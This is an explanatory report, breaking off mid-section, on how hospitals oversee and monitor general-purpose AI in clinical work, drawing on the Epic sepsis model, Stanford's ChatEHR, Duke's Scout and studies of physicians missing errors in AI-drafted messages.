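# Human oversight and monitoring of general-purpose AI across clinical tasks

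## General-purpose AI in clinical work and how it is overseen

Human oversight of clinical AI means checking what an AI system produces in patient care, correcting it, and switching the system off if necessary. For a long time, each medical AI system did one job, and oversight meant assessing how well it did that job. Hospitals now also use general-purpose models, which perform many tasks without being separately trained or tested for each one. These are usually large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and write text in response to instructions. The same model may summarize a patient's record before a visit and then draft the reply to that patient's question about a rash.

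Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, compared narrow medical AI models with generalist ones, which were then still largely a forecast. In their example of a narrow model, developers label every chest X-ray in the training data as positive or negative for pneumonia, and the finished model detects only pneumonia and cannot write the radiology report. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. With a generalist model, the user describes a new task in ordinary language and the model attempts it without retraining. This is convenient but makes oversight harder, because nobody has tested the model on a task that a clinician makes up on the spot.

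### Overseeing one task: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict it. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory results and medications, and combines them into a risk score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

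Checking such a model takes a lot of work but is conceptually simple. The inputs are always the same kinds of data, and within hours or days it becomes clear whether the patient had sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a case as sepsis when clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics, and a standard score of organ function had worsened by two or more points around the same time. These orders and measurements are in the record, so software can label thousands of hospital stays without anyone rereading the charts.

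Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. At the University of Michigan, one of the four health systems in the study, about 41 of every 1,000 hospital visits in the analysis involved sepsis. At a threshold giving 60% sensitivity, the model flags 25 of those 41 and misses 16. Its specificity at that threshold was 83%, so it raises 163 false alarms among the 959 visits without sepsis. Staff therefore get 188 alerts, of which 13% are correct.

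Sensitivity and specificity can also describe anything that checks AI output, with errors as the cases to detect. Suppose 10 of 100 drafted messages contain a mistake. A checker that flags 8 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if it passes 81 of the 90 sound drafts, its specificity is 90%. It also wrongly flags the other 9 sound drafts, which is more than the 8 mistakes it caught.

Many hospitals installed the first Epic model without doing this exercise themselves. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an area under the curve of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in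 *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies and found similarly poor performance, with an area under the curve of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% at the usual alert threshold, meaning that the model missed two in three cases of sepsis.

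The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. The company had used billing codes, a definition that one of the researchers calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. So even in the easy case, a "known outcome" depends on how the outcome is defined.

The second version of Epic's model, from 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. It beat the first version at all four health systems in the 2026 study, with areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score at which it reached 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still ran the old one.

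People who monitor single-task models also expect performance to decline, because developers fit each model to one population and patients then change. The early weeks of COVID-19 are a rough example of such a change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

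The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and that alone could explain why a larger share of them set off an alert. Counting the alerts was still informative here, because every alert meant the same thing.

### When one model does many jobs

How much of this carries over to a general-purpose model depends on how the hospital uses it. In a fixed task, the hospital sets the instructions and the data in advance. For example, software might send the day's notes on every inpatient to the model each evening, with the same request for a nursing handoff summary. The input is then about as predictable as it was for sepsis. In open chat, clinicians can type any request, such as asking whether a patient has ever reacted to contrast dye or asking for a letter to her employer. Nobody can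 list the inputs beforehand, and the hospital can learn very little from the number of chats about whether anything has gone wrong.

Most clinical tasks given to general-purpose AI have no known outcome to check the output against. A few do, such as screening patients against fixed criteria, where an expert can later determine who qualified. But no later event in the record shows that a summary was wrong, so someone has to check it against the chart.

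An AI-drafted discharge summary for a woman who takes 2.5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, and is allergic to penicillin could contain several kinds of error. If the summary mentions diabetes and her record does not, that is an unsupported claim, usually called a hallucination. If it gives the warfarin dose as 5 mg, it contradicts the record, which is usually called an inaccuracy. If it leaves out the allergy, that is an omission of clinically relevant information, even though every sentence in the summary may be true. If her doctor skims the draft, finds it fluent and signs it with the wrong dose, the likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

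In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the assumption that a model's performance will decline over time. They argue that a model trained for one task on one population always fits that population a little too closely, so it will get worse as patients start to differ from the training data, and a hospital can monitor for this. A large language model has no such fit to lose, because its developers did not train it on the hospital's patients or for the specific task. Often nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained. The model's performance will still vary as medical knowledge changes, someone rewords its standing instructions, or the supplier changes the model, possibly without the hospital knowing. It may also behave differently with different groups of patients, in ways that are hard to predict.

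This argument is based on how the models are built, and the paper does not test it on a deployed system. It is also no reason to measure less often. If it is right, a hospital has to look for sudden changes as well as slow ones, with less idea of where to look. Kellogg and colleagues propose organising this monitoring by capability, meaning a general function that many clinical tasks rely on. For example, discharge summaries and nursing handoffs both depend on summarising.

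The older approach is also not developed enough for hospitals to simply extend it. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews of the literature on clinical AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but they agreed little on methods or on how bad a result must be before someone acts. Mature evidence from systems in routine care was sparse.

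### What hospitals use in late 2026

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that produces text, and 69% used predictive AI, which includes the sepsis model. This was the first year in which more hospitals used generative AI than predictive AI.

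Growth was fast, though slightly slower than the headline suggests. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put adoption of tools built into the record system at 31.5% for 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so adoption of these tools roughly doubled in a year.

| Use of AI that produces text | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
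|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded visits | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Chatbot for patients | 32% |
| Preparing requests for insurer approval | 30% |
| Summarising the chart when a patient moves between settings | 26% |

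Hospitals with at least one of these uses had about four on average. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from the supplier of their health record system, so at least 46% had both. The survey records whether a hospital uses a tool, but not how many of its staff use it. It closed in October 2025, so the shares are probably higher now.

Physicians themselves gave rather different answers. The headline figure of 81% in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, counts "awareness or use". Of the physicians surveyed, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. The hospital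 survey has no separate category for this use. Chart summaries stood at 28% and draft replies to patients at 19%.

Note drafting and message drafting are mostly fixed tasks in which the software picks the data and the clinician receives a draft. In record chat, the clinician asks open-ended questions inside the patient's record and the model answers from the chart. The newest arrangement starts with a general assistant and connects it to the record system. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could link Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, with UCSF Health in San Francisco among the pilot partners, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A clinician can ask what has changed in a patient's medications, and the assistant can point to the evidence in the chart. The connection is read-only. According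 to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, it cannot place orders, alter the record or message patients, and clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record.

OpenAI had physicians rate the answers before launch. Across 4,363 ratings in 27 clinical uses, they judged an average of 99.1% of responses safe. The lowest rate was 97.9%, for reviewing medication history and safety, where about six of 284 responses were not judged safe. These are good results, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the evaluation covered only uses chosen beforehand, while clinicians can also use the product for other tasks.

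### The forms of oversight

Most ways of checking general-purpose AI in clinical work differ in whether the check comes before or after the output affects care, and in whether it covers every output or only some.

| | Every output | A selection |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A physician reads each drafted message before sending it | Software holds back only the drafts that mention a drug dose, and a pharmacist reads those |
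| After use | A second AI model compares each of yesterday's summaries with the chart | Two physicians grade 100 of last month's 10,000 summaries |

In pre-use review (the top left cell), often called "human in the loop", a person checks each output before it affects care. It is the only one of the four in which a person has the chance to catch every error before it reaches the patient, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully that person reads. In a sampled audit (the bottom right cell), experts check a selected share of outputs after they have been used to estimate how often errors occur. If the two physicians find 4 bad summaries in 100, the hospital can estimate an error rate of 4%, with considerable uncertainty, but it still does not know which of the other 9,900 patients have a bad summary in their records.

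The second AI model in the bottom left cell is an automated judge, which grades or fact-checks the first model's output. Hospitals can use one in any of the cells, for instance to choose which drafts the pharmacist sees. Like any other checker, a judge makes mistakes and has a sensitivity and a specificity.

A reference set is a collection of cases with answers that experts have agreed on, such as 200 old charts with approved summaries. After the supplier updates the model, the hospital runs it on these cases again to see whether its performance has changed. The reference set falls outside the grid because it involves no current patients.

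Any of these can form part of monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring a deployed system, with someone responsible for acting on the results. An audit done at launch counts as monitoring only if it is repeated, for example every month, and a named person reads the results and can switch the tool off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

All of these arrangements face the same four pressures. The models produce a large volume of output, and judging it takes varied expertise, since a chemotherapy summary and a billing code need different reviewers. Those reviewers have limited attention. Clinicians may also use a general-purpose model for unregistered tasks, which no one is assigned to check.

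## Monitoring ChatEHR at Stanford

Staff at Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, built ChatEHR (EHR stands for electronic health record). The software runs general-purpose models on patients' records, for both fixed tasks and open chat. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports ChatEHR's usage figures, its error rates and many of the instructions given to the models. These details are enough to work out what each kind of check can catch and roughly how much labour it takes.

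### How ChatEHR works

In January 2024 Stanford gave its staff a secure chat website, but they had to paste in text from the chart, which limited its use for long records. ChatEHR removes that step. When a clinician opens it inside a patient's chart, the software fetches the record and places it in the model's context window, the text a model can work from at one time. The clinician can narrow the record to certain dates or kinds of data, such as notes or laboratory results. If the record is still too long for the model, the software splits it into parts, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers.

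Standing instructions tell the model to answer only from the patient's notes and to say so when the notes do not contain the answer. The team chose these instructions from three versions after a physician scored 150 answers about ten patients' records. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes a single gateway that handles and logs every request to every model. Much of the monitoring depends on these logs.

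Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the project's web page, lists seven fixed tasks. Four search for patients who could move to a unit for less acute care, who need extra medical care around an operation, who may have a surgical infection, or who might qualify for inpatient hospice care. Two sort referrals, and the last reviews billing accounts.

On 9 September 2025, the open chat became available to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Before using it, they watch a training video, which stresses that they must verify the output before basing a decision on it. In principle, then, the person who asked for a response always reviews it before use. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and about 100 used the chat on a typical day.

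### Three kinds of monitoring: the hospice screen

The hospice screen goes through about 600 charts a day and finds 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible. A clinician then reviews the flagged patients and records whether they agree with the model. Shah Lab estimates that the screen saves 18 to 20 hours of chart review a day.

Stanford monitors this screen, like its other AI systems, for system integrity (whether the software runs and receives the right data), performance (whether the output is correct) and impact (whether anyone acts on the output and benefits from it). Keyes, Callahan and colleagues designed this framework around the action that should follow a bad result (*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025). Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond to a change and how.

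The job titles in the table come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of that paper by the software vendor OwnYourAI, and apply to the framework in general. The actions are also examples of what Stanford does across its systems.

| | Metric for the hospice screen | Who responds | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Failed runs, response times, errors in fetching data | Data and operations engineers | Find and repair the fault |
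| Performance | Clinicians' agreement that flagged patients are suitable (81%) | Data scientists and informaticists | Rewrite the instructions or switch to another model |
| Impact | Share of confirmed patients referred to inpatient hospice (20%) | Business analysts and the department that owns the tool | Change the workflow, expand the tool or retire it |

If the model flags 30 patients in one day, clinicians will agree with about 24 of the flags and refer about five of those patients. Not referring the other 19 isn't necessarily a mistake, because Stanford counts a flag as correct if the patient may become suitable for hospice later, and some patients or families presumably decline. But a hospital that tracked only the 81% agreement rate would not know that most correctly flagged patients were not being referred. According to OwnYourAI, Stanford reviewed all three kinds of metric after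 the hospice pilot and then approved wider use.

The 81% figure is also incomplete, because it covers only the patients the model flagged. If no one opens the other 560 or more charts, no one gives feedback on any eligible patients the model missed. Stanford also cannot use one pass mark for all its fixed tasks. For the surgical infection screen, the target is for reviewers to confirm 10% of flagged cases, because the hospital would rather check many false alarms than miss an infection. The screen for transfers to less acute care has no performance figure, because Stanford introduced it before it was consistently collecting feedback.

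### Fixed tasks have reference sets

For each new fixed task, Stanford builds a reference set and reruns it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. The team also periodically fetches some of the set's patient records again and compares them with the stored versions. A difference may mean that the data connection has broken or that clinicians now document something elsewhere.

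Success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, even when both involve summarising. In Stanford's 2024 pilots, which used older models, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the summaries of nursing shifts.

The best published data on a ChatEHR fixed task concern surgical co-management, in which hospital physicians help surgeons care for patients with complicated medical conditions. Every day the model reads the anaesthesia notes and medication lists for the next day's operations and marks each patient as suitable, possibly suitable or unsuitable. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) started with a reference set of 232 past operations in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*. Three of the researchers reviewed the charts together until they agreed on each answer.

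On this set, OpenAI's o3-mini had a sensitivity of 91%. The physicians on duty at the time had found only 55% of the eligible patients. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, found 23%, too few for the job. Stanford chose o3-mini, which performed about as well as the more expensive models.

The researchers then followed the screen in daily use from September 2025 to February 2026. It processed 6,193 operations, and physicians recorded their own decision for 1,077 (17%). Against those decisions, sensitivity was 94% but specificity was 74%, whereas o3-mini had scored at least 95% on the reference set. Physicians agreed with 58% of the flags. Shah and colleagues had earlier reported 77.9% positive feedback for the same screen, possibly because they counted feedback differently.

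Much of the apparent decline came from rules that were not in the instructions. For example, the service does not cover patients who go to intensive care after surgery, but the model kept flagging them. The physicians' decisions were also an unreliable standard. They had chosen 19 patients whom the model had passed over, but a review found that the model had misread the chart in only two of these cases and had been right in at least eight. The researchers also reviewed 15 patients whom physicians had rejected as not complex enough and whom the service never saw, and found that six clearly met the criteria.

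The published rates imply that physicians gave feedback on about 480 of the 1,582 flagged cases (30%) but only about 595 of the 4,611 others (13%). This makes the screen look more sensitive than it probably is, because the missed patients are in the group that got less feedback. If the cases without feedback resemble those with feedback in each group, the model flagged about 920 eligible patients and missed about 150. Its sensitivity would then be 86% instead of 94%, and its specificity would be about 87% instead of 74%.

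These are problems of interpretation, and Stanford could solve most of them by having experts check a random selection of cases. Because the task stays the same, Stanford can compare results from month to month. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford, said in a 2025 conference talk that rising disagreement from clinicians suggests something has gone wrong. Doctors may have changed how they write their notes, or the prompt may need adjusting. The data science team then has to fix the problem.

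### Open chat has to be sorted afterwards

The chat has no equivalent. Stanford can build reference sets for common requests, but Keyes considers it impossible to test every task a clinician might bring to the model, and too expensive even if it were possible. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, which the ChatEHR team later published in *Nature Medicine*, also concludes that benchmarks are not sufficient for monitoring conversations that clinicians direct.

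So the team sorts the requests after users have made them. First, a language model rewrites each request as a short label, so "Can you please generate a discharge summary for this patient?" becomes "Generate discharge summaries". A second program converts the labels into lists of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups them into 1,000 clusters. Merging nearly identical clusters left 849 types of medical task. Producing summaries accounted for 30.3% of requests and looking something up in the record for 27.6%, but there were many rarer tasks.

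The model also assigned each request to one of five language tasks, including question answering and summarisation. Two clinicians judged the medical labels of 100 random requests, and another two judged the language labels. On average, they agreed with 73.5% of the medical labels and 69.5% of the language labels. Given this level of disagreement, a rise in complaints labelled "drug interactions" might be about something else.

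Some of the disagreement may come from the sorting instructions, which Shah and colleagues published in full. One example labels a question about whether any of a patient's drugs causes dry mouth as a check for drug interactions, although dry mouth would be a side effect. In the instructions for language tasks, an example request for a discharge summary is given the number for text classification as the correct answer, although summarisation has its own number. If the version in use contained the same error, it could have put some summaries in the wrong category.

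The language label determines which responses Stanford checks for errors, and the label depends on how the user phrases the request. "Summarize this patient's medical history" counts as summarisation, while "What is this patient's medical history?" counts as question answering, though the doctor wants the same thing in both cases.

### Errors in the summaries

Stanford sampled 10% of the conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025. The sample contained 2,387 responses, of which 719 were summaries by the definition above. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each summary with relevant passages from the patient's record. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were hallucinations and 1.60 were inaccuracies.

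This was slightly better than in the July 2025 pilot, when the average was 2.49 across 447 summaries. Staff who reviewed the pilot errors mostly found muddled sequences of events, wrong numbers and actions attributed to the wrong person. Some summaries also got the overall plan wrong, for instance by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

The number of unsupported claims per summary varied widely around the average. Half of the 719 summaries had no more than one. That half can account for at most 360 of the roughly 1,675 unsupported claims, so the other half must have averaged more than three and a half each. A typical user may see a summary with one small mistake, while a colleague with a more complicated patient sees one with five.

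The published results make it hard to tell how dangerous the mistakes were. They contain only the number of claims, although the judge's instructions also call for rating the potential harm of each summary from 1 (none) to 5 (death). Naming the wrong author of a note and giving the wrong potassium level each count as one inaccuracy.

The method also cannot find omissions, because it only checks whether the record supports what the summary says. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy would get a perfect score if everything in it was true. The judge also checked only summaries, so the other 70% of responses in the sample have no measured error rate. These include most answers to direct questions, such as whether a patient has recently had chemotherapy, where a single wrong answer could matter more than several errors in a long summary.

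### What it would take to review everything

The chat produced 23,633 responses in those 12 weeks. If independent reviewers spent five minutes on each one, they would need about 1,970 hours, or 164 hours a week, which is full-time work for four people. About 100 people used the chat each day, out of roughly 7,000 who were eligible. With 1,000 daily users asking questions at the same rate, Stanford would need about 40 reviewers.

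Five minutes per response is an assumption, and probably too low for a summary of several years of notes. Stanford estimates the value of the chat by assuming that each query saves a clinician 10 minutes of searching the chart. A reviewer checking that nothing was missing would have to do much of that search. At 10 minutes per response, the hospital would need eight reviewers, and the review would take as much time as the chat had saved.

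Stanford values the time saved at about $2.2 million a year, based on 50 hours a day at $120 an hour. At the same hourly rate, even the five-minute review of the answers would cost about $1 million a year, some fifty times the roughly $20,000 cost of generating them with the models.

Use has also grown since then. By July 2026, Shah Lab counted more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, compared with 23,000 sessions in the first three months. Even if each of the later sessions had only one response, reviewing them would have kept about eight people busy. The lab's update describes who uses the chat and for what but gives no newer error rate, so the 2.33 figure is now a year old.

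Four reviewers could not do the job in any case, because no four people have the necessary expertise. The heaviest users of the chat are in diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases, followed by nuclear medicine. The five most common tasks include reviews of cancer history, reviews of heart disease and lists of what is preventing a patient from going home. An oncologist could judge whether a summary describes chemotherapy correctly but might not notice a mistake in how it describes a heart ultrasound, and a case manager may be the best judge of discharge problems. In practice, four full-time posts would mean a few hours a week from dozens of specialists, who are the busy people the chat is supposed to help.

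Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have a similar tool called Scout, and their logs show the range of use more clearly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks over 11 months, with 46,485 different prompts. The users came from 38 specialty categories, and the largest, general internal and hospital medicine, made up less than 15% of users.

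An incident at Duke shows why the reviewer's background matters. In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that drafted hospital discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. None of the faulty summaries reached a patient's chart. Duke instructed the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate a dose, first for that task and later for all of Scout.

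### Feedback from users

Asking users to report errors is much cheaper than hiring reviewers. ChatEHR has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response and a box for describing what was wrong. About 5% of users provide feedback, which would be around 50 of the 1,075 who had completed the training. Two-thirds of the feedback is positive. Among the five most common medical tasks, the positive share ranges from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge.

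It is unclear what a thumbs-up means. When users explicitly asked for a summary, 67.3% of their ratings were positive, although the average summary contained more than two unsupported claims. Most of the errors may have been too minor to bother users, or users may not have noticed them. Someone who requests a summary because they have no time to read the chart will have difficulty spotting the summary's errors, and even more difficulty spotting its omissions.

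In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report user feedback on their Louvain deployment, a chat tool built into the record system of a Belgian university hospital. In a small pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 responses, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the tool to all its physicians, nurses and students for routine use. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages but left only 190 ratings, fewer than one per hundred responses.

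The researchers suspect that the pilot physicians were unusually keen because they had volunteered and knew they were being studied. A Stanford pilot described in *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* fits this explanation. Over two months, 26 clinicians generated 783 hospital chart summaries and commented on 124 of them (16%). A hospital that plans its monitoring around the feedback it gets in a pilot will therefore probably receive less than it expects.

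Physicians in the Belgian pilot left few comments. Omission was the most common reason they gave for a negative rating, accounting for six of 16, compared with two factual errors and one hallucination. In one case the assistant could read imaging reports but apparently not pathology reports. The hallucinated statement, that doctors were considering palliative care, was not in the record, but the physician noted that it was true.

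Positive ratings did not always mean that the answer was right, so counting them alone would have missed some errors. One physician gave a thumbs-up and then described how the assistant had failed to reproduce the details of an eye operation from a letter. Another praised a response's accuracy while correcting its advice on osteoporosis for a woman taking tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug.

This kind of feedback can reveal a broken data connection or an unexpected type of error, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because a missing rating might mean the answer was good, the user was busy or a mistake went unnoticed. Griot and colleagues doubt that continuous human supervision is feasible once such a tool is part of daily work. They suggest checking samples of conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe responses.

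Stanford's figures on the chat's impact cover usage, costs and estimated time savings, but not patients' outcomes. Users have also described cases where the chat helped. One user reported that a lymph node biopsy remained unexplained after almost 70 laboratory stains, until ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital in the record, which led the pathologists to a definite answer. But nobody has counted how often the chat helps in this way, or how often a wrong answer misleads a doctor.

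### Turning chat requests into fixed tasks

Duke is trying to reduce the problem by moving popular requests out of open chat. Scout users can save a prompt and run it again on other patients, and Duke requires more evidence as more people use the prompt. Clinicians can use their own saved prompts without further testing if they check each result. Before a prompt can be shared with a group of up to about five people, the local team must test it on at least five patients, with a success rate above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance, so a test on only five patients must succeed for all of them.

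Duke requires at least 30 evaluated runs for groups of six to 20 users, and the evaluation must also cover safety. A prompt approved for the whole health system gets continuing automated fact-checks, and major findings must go to the governance committee. Each saved prompt has an identifier, and Duke logs every use of the prompt. If a defect is found, staff can identify who may have received a faulty answer. They can also retest the prompt when the model changes.

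This gives a typed chat request most of the advantages of one of Stanford's fixed tasks. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The approach also covers little of what clinicians do so far. By August 2026 users had saved 752 prompts, but only two had completed approval for the whole health system. Saved prompts of all kinds accounted for 19% of the tasks on Scout. For the rest, users typed something new or reused a prompt they had not saved to the library.

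## Clinicians checking AI-drafted patient messages

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website connected to their health record. In hospitals that use AI drafting, software sends each incoming message to a general-purpose model, usually with some information from the chart, and a suggested reply appears in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can edit and send the draft, or ignore it and write their own reply.

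Drafting patient messages is a fixed task, so a hospital can test the AI with a reference set before launch. In daily use, the main safeguard is pre-use review by clinicians, which only works if they notice the errors. Clinicians seem well placed to do this review because they have medical training and may know the patient. They also have to deal with the message anyway, so the hospital doesn't need extra reviewers, as it would to check every ChatEHR response.

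### An experiment with four planted errors

In 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, published a simulation testing how clinicians check AI-drafted patient messages. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send" (Biro and Ratwani, *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*). Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

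One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

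Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Pre-use review therefore had a sensitivity of about 33%, much lower than a hospital would probably accept from software doing the same job.

For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital can easily monitor how many drafts its clinicians edit, but a high count doesn't show that they are catching errors, because they may fix a draft's tone without noticing a problem with the diagnosis.

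PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 95% of the 20 physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% found them trustworthy and 70% found them accurate, while 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. Fifteen considered the drafts safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message containing an error.

The study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The participants all worked for one hospital system, though at 13 sites. The exercise put no real patients at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual. All of them had AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

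### Why reviewers miss errors

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes several psychological effects that could explain these results. People tend to become less vigilant when the system they are watching is rarely wrong. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. Serious errors are presumably rarer in a real inbox, so a physician might read hundreds of acceptable drafts before seeing a dangerous one.

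People also find it hard to look past an obvious solution once they have seen it. A physician who first reads a common explanation for a child's illness, such as a stomach virus, may not go on to consider a rarer one. If the physician already suspected a virus, the draft seems to confirm it.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani. Spending two minutes checking each draft against the chart would take more than an hour and a half a day, even though the hospital introduced the drafts to save time.

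Fluent writing may be another cause, since a confident, well-written reply can seem more reliable than it is, but the evidence is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no studies that had tested it directly.

Omissions are a particular problem because the draft shows no visible error. A clinician can check a wrong dose against the chart, but has to think of a missing possible diagnosis unprompted, which is most of the work of answering the message.

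In a separate simulation, Biro and Ratwani found that omissions were also the most common error in AI-drafted visit notes. Two AI scribes listened to scripted patient visits and produced 44 draft notes with a total of 127 errors. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

### Randomised evidence on flawed advice

The MedStar study had no comparison group, but a trial of diagnostic advice did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers offered half the physicians unmodified recommendations and the other half recommendations with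 deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases.

Physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the reasoning in the answers. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it.

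If the physicians had caught every error, the two groups should have scored about the same. The average difference between them probably understates the effect of the errors, because three of the six cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

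Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures come from a single narrow task with an unusually high error rate, so they don't predict how often a physician will accept a bad draft message.

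There is also some evidence that doctors resist a model's influence in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers reasoned that physicians who adopted PreA's assessments would write different notes from physicians working without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

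This eases the worry that physicians will generally rely on the model instead of their own judgment. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch its errors. Notes would look alike whenever the chatbot and the physician agreed, so comparing them reveals little about how a physician handles the occasional bad suggestion.

### How clinicians use drafts in practice

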